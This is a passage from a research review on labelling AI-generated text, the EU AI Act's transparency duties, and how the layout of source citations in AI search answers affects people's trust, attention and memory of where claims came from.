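Labels more often change how people rate the text. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information*, gave people health information written by professionals or a language model, and labelled some of each as human and some as AI. Participants trusted text more when it was labelled as human, regardless of its actual source, but they also trusted the model's text more than the professionals'.

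These results are compatible because readers can rate a text as less trustworthy and still accept its conclusions. A drop in trust is therefore weak evidence that a label will stop them from repeating a claim.

### Marking down work by AI

People also rate creative writing lower when they believe that an AI model wrote it or helped to write it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments on this effect with 27,491 participants. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, and the drop apparently occurred because the work seemed less authentic. Raj told PsyPost that the researchers kept the text the same and changed only what people believed about its author, so the results don't measure the quality of AI writing.

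Authenticity probably matters less in a factual answer than in a poem, so the 6.2% penalty may not apply to research tools. But if a similar penalty exists there, labels could reduce honest confusion while also giving people a reason to remove them before passing the text on.

### Remembering the label

Metzger and colleagues found that people hardly remembered AI authorship, and in a study by Bell and colleagues, students soon forgot advertising labels they had noticed. Spearing and colleagues repeated the author's name to make sure people noticed it, but then asked them about economics and trust in AI, not about who had written the article.

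A single label on a whole answer may be easier to remember than a label on every sentence, because readers have only one fact to retain. But someone who remembers that a claim came from an AI answer doesn't know whether the tool found it in a document. A user who copies one sentence into their notes will also usually lose the label.

### Arguments for and against labels

The best argument for labels is that readers can't reliably identify AI text by themselves. Spearing and colleagues cite a study in which people recognised AI-generated misinformation about the war in Ukraine with only 59% accuracy, and guessed too often that a person had written it. A label is an easy way to supply that information. It could stop someone from quoting a model's words and crediting them to the wildlife trust, even if it doesn't change what they believe about bats. When the text is accurate, a label doesn't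 need to change readers' beliefs.

One objection is that readers will stop noticing labels that appear everywhere. Six of Prajod and colleagues' participants compared the detailed disclosures to cookie banners and terms of use, and expected people to skip them. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it could not test whether people develop this habit. A more basic problem is that when all of a tool's answers are AI-generated, labeling every answer doesn't help readers tell one answer or sentence from another. Marking only the sentences that came from the model's memory would give readers more information with fewer labels.

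Fifteen participants suggested a short label that expands when someone wants more detail. That would reduce clutter, but users of research tools rarely open citations, so they may not expand the labels either.

Another objection is that labels make people distrust accurate text. Suppose 90 of every 100 sentences in a tool's answers are true, and a label lowers the share that readers accept by five percentage points for true and false sentences alike. Out of every 100 sentences, readers would reject 4.5 more true ones and 0.5 more false ones. The ratio of false to true rejections would be higher for a tool that is wrong more often.

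Defenders of labels can reply that the effect is often small. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), based on a representative sample of British adults, found limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. More precise wording might also help if readers distrust labeled text because they assume it was fully automated. But more detail can also have drawbacks. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, tested labels on 60 Chinese high school students. A simple label raised trust in AI bots that replied to posts, but lowered trust in news posts with AI images. A more detailed label slightly reduced trust in the bots and strongly reduced the students' willingness to share the news posts. Each group had about 20 students, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but a label that works well in one setting may not work in another.

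Labelling some content can make the rest look human or verified, which is the objection most relevant to research tools. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled images. Similarly, if the tool marked only the echolocation sentence in the bat answer as coming from memory, readers might think the survey confirmed the unmarked sentence about midnight, which neither document supports by itself.

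A tool could label the origin of every sentence. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI-generated and real faces, labelled both kinds and suggests that this could reduce ambiguity. It leaves open whether labelling both would make people less confident about unlabelled content.

Full labelling would also make wrong labels more harmful, because readers would have little reason to doubt them. The face study found no evidence that people could reliably tell whether a face was AI-generated, so they would have trouble noticing a mislabelled one. Readers would have the same trouble with mislabelled claims in an AI answer, and the best method Abbas and colleagues tested for identifying claims a model made from memory was right less than half the time.

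### What EU law requires

Three of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act concern AI-generated text. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Eunews (2026), systems on the market before August had until 2 December to meet the marking requirements. The law firm Sidley, writing before the final adoption, noted that the delay affected only the marking duty.

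| Duty | Who must comply | Does it reach an answer in a research tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | The tool's provider | Generally yes |
| Mark generated text in a form that software can detect | The tool's provider | Generally yes |
| Disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | The organisation or professional using the AI | Probably only if someone publishes the answer |

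The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The guidelines count chatbots as interactive systems, and a single question and reply as an interaction. They exclude AI search that retrieves information without generating or changing content. ChatGPT and Perplexity should therefore be covered, but not a search engine that only ranks links. An AI summary above search results probably falls under the duty too, since it is a generated reply to a query.

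One prominent notice before a person first uses the system will usually meet the first duty. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as legal or health advice, but also wants providers to avoid "banner blindness". The guidelines also require disclosure for "specific outputs" when a service mixes AI replies with human-curated content. "Outputs" probably means whole replies rather than sentences within one, because the passage also covers replies that people review and send themselves. The rule therefore probably doesn't require providers to separate the wildlife trust's quotation from the model's sentences, though it could be read that way.

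The marking duty covers text that mixes generated and human writing, but not output that only reproduces existing content. Providers can use watermarks or metadata, which readers see only if they run the text through a detection tool. The guidelines do not require providers to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed. A provider could therefore comply by marking the whole bat answer as AI-generated, without recording which sentences came from the survey.

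The publication duty doesn't apply to text that someone has reviewed and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. The Act also exempts people from its duties for AI users when their use is purely personal and non-professional, and the guidelines give students' homework as an example. A student who hands in the bat answer as their own research therefore doesn't break the Act's disclosure rules, though they may well break their school's.

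## Layouts that keep sources and generated text apart

A label shows who wrote a text only if readers notice and understand it. A layout can convey some of the same information by position, with documents in one part of the screen and the model's writing in another. People also use location as one of the details for working out where a memory came from, so users may remember a claim's source more easily if they saw the claim in a box under a wildlife trust's name than if they saw it in the middle of a paragraph.

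The table shows seven layouts for the bat answer, starting with those that separate documents from generated text the least.

| Layout | What the user sees | What could help the user identify the source later |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote list | The answer, with the survey and the notice listed below it | The sources' names, but at a distance from the claims |
| Collapsible list | The answer, with a button that opens the list | The same names, and the act of opening the list |
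| Hover card | The survey's title and a snippet, while the pointer is on a citation | A name next to one claim, for a moment |
| Aligned sidebar | The title and snippet, always beside the sentence that cites them | A name and a fixed place on the screen |
| Highlighted source passage | The survey itself, with the relevant lines marked | The document's own wording and appearance |
| Quotation set apart | The survey's words in a separate block under the trust's name | Which words the model did not write |
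| Results page with no answer | Links and snippets | A separate page for each source, and the effort of choosing and reading it |

The first four layouts keep the generated answer in one block and differ only in where they put the source details. They make it easier to see which page a citation points to, but they don't show whether the model used that page. A sidebar would put the survey's title next to the sentence on echolocation, which the model wrote from memory, and this might make users more likely to believe the sentence came from the survey. The last three layouts show users a document's own words. A results page has no generated answer to confuse with the documents, though another model may have written some of the pages.

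### Source cards in four positions

In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) compared the first four layouts with an interface that showed no sources. They asked 394 American adults to research a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write at least 50 words about it. Participants had at least four exchanges with a chatbot that searched the web. In every layout with sources, a card showed each source's title, site name and a snippet of its text.

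A follow-up, *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), tested the same four layouts on 372 people but left out the group that saw no sources. Participants first watched a video about their layout. They also had to cite at least four sources, which they could do by dragging a citation into their essay. The table gives averages per participant.

| Layout | Hovers over source cards, 2025 | Hovers over source cards, 2026 | Sources opened, 2026 | Total reading time, 2026 |
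|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footnote list | 26.7 | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Aligned sidebar | 24.0 | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

Participants hovered far more over cards that were always visible. This probably overstates how much attention they paid, because a pointer crossing a card on its way down the page may also count as a hover. But the differences were large and similar in both experiments.

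Participants opened the most sources with the collapsible list, where they had to click to learn much about a source, and the fewest with the hover card, which showed a preview that may have satisfied their curiosity. A hover card could therefore help users learn a source's name but make them less likely to visit the page, where they would find more details to remember.

Participants with the collapsible list read for longer in total because they opened more sources. Dividing He and Liu's average total reading time by the average number of sources opened gives about 15 seconds per source for the collapsible list and 18 to 20 seconds for the other layouts. These averages don't support He and Liu's suggestion that participants with the collapsible list read more deeply once they had opened a source.

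The task may matter more than the layout. In the 2025 experiment, which did not require citations, participants clicked on sources an average of 0.85 times with the collapsible list and 0.32 times with the hover card. In the follow-up, the average was about five times as high for the list and four times as high for the card. The video and the dragging feature may explain some of the increase, but having to cite sources also gives people a good reason to look at them.

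### Effects on learning and writing

In the 2025 experiment, participants who saw the footnote list or the sidebar reported learning less than those who saw no sources when there were few citations. This gap shrank as the number of citations grew.

He and Liu estimated that the sidebar's effect on reported knowledge was −1.93 with no citations and rose by 0.08 with each one, so it reached zero at about 24 citations (1.93 ÷ 0.08). The footnote list's effect reached zero at about 26 (1.28 ÷ 0.05). Participants in the follow-up, which used the same search model, saw about 26 citations on average. If participants in the first experiment saw a similar number, a typical participant would have reported learning about as much with either layout as with no sources.

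However, participants were less interested in the topic when they saw the collapsible list, the hover card or the sidebar. For the hover card and the sidebar, it would have taken about 40 citations to make up the difference. The sidebar also increased participants' agreement with the claims about their topic, so a layout that makes sources prominent may make an answer more persuasive. The layouts had little effect on opinions of the chatbot. Of 48 estimates for credibility, satisfaction and similar ratings, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

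These are all participants' ratings of themselves or the chatbot. Nobody tested what participants had learned. The number of citations each person saw depended on the chatbot's replies, so people who saw more citations may also have asked different questions.

The follow-up used a language model to grade the essays. With the sidebar, essays combined sources better as the number of citations rose. The estimates put the sidebar ahead of the collapsible list from about 22 citations (1.53 ÷ 0.07), so the average participant would have gained slightly. While drafting, sidebar users also looked at a citation immediately after an action in their essay 52% of the time, compared with 32% for users of the collapsible list. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar acts as an external memory for evidence, which is plausible, but it would help only while the sidebar is on the screen.

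The layouts had no significant effect on trust or on how transparent the chatbot seemed. He and Liu conclude that designers can make users work harder to evaluate sources without losing their trust, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that the layouts had equal effects. The result also suggests that transparency ratings are a poor guide to what users know about sources, since some participants could see every source's name and others had to click to see it.

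Liang, Yang and Sun (2026) found in *How Should Generative AI Cite Sources?* that a list of sources and in-text citations each made an AI system seem more transparent. Using both produced the highest ratings, but only by a small margin. Simple citations can therefore make a tool seem transparent, whether or not users can tell which source a claim came from.

### Where people look on a search page

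Google's results pages often combine two of these approaches, with a generated answer at the top and ordinary links below. In *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026), 36 people, mostly young and highly educated, each completed ten search tasks on rebuilt Google pages of this kind. The researchers removed the source links from the original AI Overviews because the links caused problems with the eye-tracking equipment.

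Participants spent an average of 27.3 seconds looking at the overview and 14.8 seconds at the ordinary results, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. The difference was largest for tasks that involved recalling a fact. It was smaller and not statistically significant for tasks that required more understanding.

Allawati and colleagues also compared their figures with those from an earlier study by other researchers. In the earlier study, the first ordinary result received 31% of viewing time on a page of links and 20% on a page with a short direct answer above the links. Allawati and colleagues found that it received 9% below an AI Overview. The studies used different people and pages, so the overview may not account for the whole drop.

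This layout separates the generated block from the links, and participants could discuss the two as different things. Of the 33 who commented on trust, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 preferred the overview, and six gave mixed answers or trusted both equally. Eight mentioned the need to check AI summaries. Four complained that the overview didn't cite its sources, but only because the researchers had removed its source links. Trust in Google's real overviews may therefore be higher than these comments suggest.

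The study measured gaze and opinions but did not test whether people remembered which block a claim came from. Looking at the overview for longer should help people remember its claims, but it had no links, so they had no document to connect those claims to. People who read the same fact in both blocks might also remember only that they had found it on Google.

In a similar study from Hamburg, *Visual cues and trust in AI-generated search results*, Brüning Genannt Wolter, Haase and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to examine visual cues in Google's AI Overviews. The study was on the programme of SEASON (2026), a conference on search engines and society, in September. It also concerns trust, not memory for sources.

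### Quoting and synthesis

A tool could keep the two kinds of text apart by quoting its sources and adding few words of its own. But quotations often make a poor answer. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured this trade-off with systems that are now old, using five types of output:

- *Extractive*: a list of passages from the sources, like search results.
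- *Quoted*: a single response made mostly of word-for-word quotations.
- *Paraphrased*: the same information in other words.
- *Entailed*: a response that may leave things out and draw conclusions, but adds nothing beyond what the quotations imply.
- *Abstractive*: a response that may also contain claims without any source.

Worledge and colleagues collected answers to 480 questions, and 31 trained raters judged how useful the answers were and whether the citations supported them. Answers became more useful and fluent, but harder to check, as they moved from extractive to abstractive. Raters took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for some abstractive answers. The share of sentences fully supported by their citations fell by more than half between the extractive output and one abstractive system. Worledge and colleagues report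 that usefulness rose by over 200%, but the scale ran from 1 to 3, so they probably mean that the score more than doubled.

One of their questions, whether the directors of two films came from the same country, shows why people want more than quotations. The quoted response combined four passages about the films and their directors without answering the question. The entailed response was no, because one director was Argentine and the other British. No source contained that answer, so a system limited to quotations could not give it.

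The bat answer has the same problem. A quoted version would put the survey's words about lit lamps beside the council's switching times and leave the reader to decide whether bats come back after midnight. The reader would not be given that conclusion, but would see that neither document contained it. Readers who drew it themselves might also be more likely to remember it as their own.

Worledge and colleagues' own systems chose quotations first, then wrote the paraphrased and entailed versions from them, so the cited passages helped produce the answer. Between 95% and 100% of these versions' citations supported at least one claim in the sentence. A tool could show the entailed answer with the quotations in a separate block, though the model might still add something from memory while rewriting.

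### Finding the passage that produced an answer

Newer systems can also write freely and then show the source passage behind an answer, but choosing the right passage is difficult. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked three models to name the sentences that had contributed to their answers. They then gave each model only those sentences and repeated the question. The models gave the same answer in 65%, 74% and 53% of cases. In the other cases, a reader shown only the named sentences would have missed something the model needed.

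Their system, BLIP, instead searches for a passage that passes this test. Suppose a model *L* gives the answer *A* to a question *Q* about a text *T*:

L(T, Q) = A

A selection of sentences *P* from that text counts as "verifiable provenance" if the model gives an equivalent answer when it has only those sentences:

L(P, Q) ≈ A

BLIP removes sentences from a document until removing any more would change the answer. Lin and colleagues developed it partly for journalists who search police records for the names of officers who used force. A journalist with a 35-page file can read a few sentences instead of the whole document. Finding those sentences costs about as much as asking the original question.

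This method suits police files, because the model is unlikely to be able to produce the officer's name without the file. It gives weaker evidence about common knowledge. If someone asked the bat tool how most European bats hunt, the answer would be "echolocation" with or without the survey, so in principle BLIP could remove every sentence and still get the same answer. An empty result would show that the model could answer without the document, but the model might still have used it, since Abbas and colleagues found that a model usually followed its passages even for facts it could produce without them.

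A research tool would probably have to test each claim separately, because an answer with several sentences can draw on several passages. It could then highlight passages in the original documents with better justification than a citation based on matching words. Users would still have to open the document to see its wording in the original layout.

### Results that users fetch themselves

People who search for a document themselves have more to remember about it, such as the words they typed and the link they chose. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 American adults each judged nine AI answers, three true, three slightly false and three very false. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a picture of the top three Google results for each question. A third group had a search bar with an editable query already in it, and had to run the search and upload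 a screenshot of the results.

The table shows the average ratings of accuracy, from 1 to 5.

| Type of answer | No search results | Results shown automatically | Results that participants fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Very false | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of false answers, and the effect didn't differ significantly by who had run the search. But only people who searched for themselves gave true answers higher ratings, and they were also the most confident in those ratings. The two sets of results were about equally relevant, and about 91% of each contained a correct answer, so better results don't explain the difference.

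Nahar and colleagues suggest that people distrust an AI system's confirmation of its own answer. Another explanation is that participants who searched could open the pages and read further, while the other group saw only a picture of the results. The experiment can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of having more to read.

It also didn't test memory. Searching should help people remember where they confirmed a claim, but it could make them forget where they first saw it. Someone who reads a claim in an AI answer and then finds it on a website may later say they found it by searching, which is only partly true. That would matter little to someone who needs a reliable source, but more to someone who has to declare how they used AI.

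### Separate documents and memory for who said what

None of these experiments on layout or searching measured how well people remembered where information came from. They recorded gaze, hovers and clicks, or used questions about trust, accuracy and learning. Research on how people read several documents on one subject gives a better idea of how separating sources from generated text might affect this memory.

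In 1999, Perfetti, Rouet and Britt proposed the documents model, an account of what readers remember from several documents. One part of the model represents the events or facts that the documents describe. The other, the intertext model, represents the documents themselves, including who wrote them and how they relate to one another. Links between the two parts record which document each piece of information came from. A reader might remember that the finding of no bats near lit lamps came from a survey and that the hours of lighting came from a council notice.

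An AI answer gives readers little help in connecting claims with their sources. It cites the wildlife trust and the council only as numbers at the ends of sentences, and it reports both documents in the same voice. A reader might reasonably remember the chatbot as the only source, or remember no source at all. Someone reading the documents separately sees each author, title and style in turn and can connect them with particular claims.

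Disagreement seems to help readers connect claims to their sources. Braasch, Rouet, Vibert and Britt (2012) gave people short news reports in which two sources either agreed or conflicted. Readers paid more attention to the sources, and remembered them better, when the claims conflicted. Readers can understand a report without tracking who said what when its claims agree, but a contradiction makes more sense if they attribute the claims to different people.

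An AI answer that obscures a disagreement between sources removes a reason to remember them. A tool could instead show the conflicting documents side by side, each under its own name. This would help only when sources disagree, and many factual questions have one uncontroversial answer.

Separating documents on the screen is also unlikely to be enough. It did little to help participants in Metzger and colleagues' study, but they had no task that involved the sources and no conflicting statements to reconcile. Participants in the study by He and Liu had to choose and cite sources, so they might have done better on the same test.

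### Tools that keep a record

Some tools record what AI contributed so that users don't have to remember it. HaLLMark, which Hoque and colleagues presented in 2024, stores a writer's exchanges with a language model and highlights the model's contributions in the text. The researchers reported that it helped the 13 creative writers who tried it keep a sense of control and ownership. This is evidence about how the tool felt to use, but a study this small can't show how many false declarations about AI use it would prevent.

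Software can identify pasted text more easily than an idea from the AI that the writer has reworded. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study claimed such ideas as their own more often than any other kind of AI contribution. To trace them, the writer would have to go back through the stored conversation.

Authorship tools also record only part of where a sentence came from. If someone pasted the bat answer into an essay, HaLLMark could mark all four sentences as coming from the model, including the wildlife trust's quotation, but it would not show that the figure of sixty nights came from the survey. He and Liu's dragging feature carries a link to the source into the essay but doesn't record who wrote the sentence before the link. A tool that stored both the source and the writer would preserve more of the information that users lose when they copy a sentence into their notes.

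### Where companies put the sources

Companies often change where they show sources, sometimes making them less visible. Google tested hiding the links in its AI Overviews until the user asked for them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Tests Hidden Links* (2025). A few months later, Google tested moving the source cards from the side of the overview to the bottom, where users had to scroll to reach them, the same site reported in *Google Tests AI Overviews With Citation Cards At Bottom* (2025).

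In July 2026, Google and OpenAI were both testing new positions for sources, according to *Google AI Mode & ChatGPT Tests Bottom Card Citations* (2026), which reports what two search specialists saw and filmed. In Google's AI Mode, the source cards moved to the bottom of the page when a user opened a product listing. In ChatGPT, a click opened a box of sources over the answer. Both trials were limited. In June, Google had appeared to try the opposite, when Search Engine Roundtable (2026) described AI answers with more source cards at the side, though its writer thought this might be a bug.

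Allawati and colleagues' participants spent about 80% of their viewing time on the part of the page visible without scrolling, which was less than half of the page. Sources at the foot of a long answer would probably get little of that time. Participants in He and Liu's study often hovered over footnote cards, but many of them needed sources for an essay. In the follow-up, people with the footnote list cited sources much less after their fourth message, apparently because the earlier cards were now further up the conversation.

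A box that opens on a click works more like the collapsible list. Some users may open it and go on to read a source, but the rest will never see the source's name and so cannot remember it.
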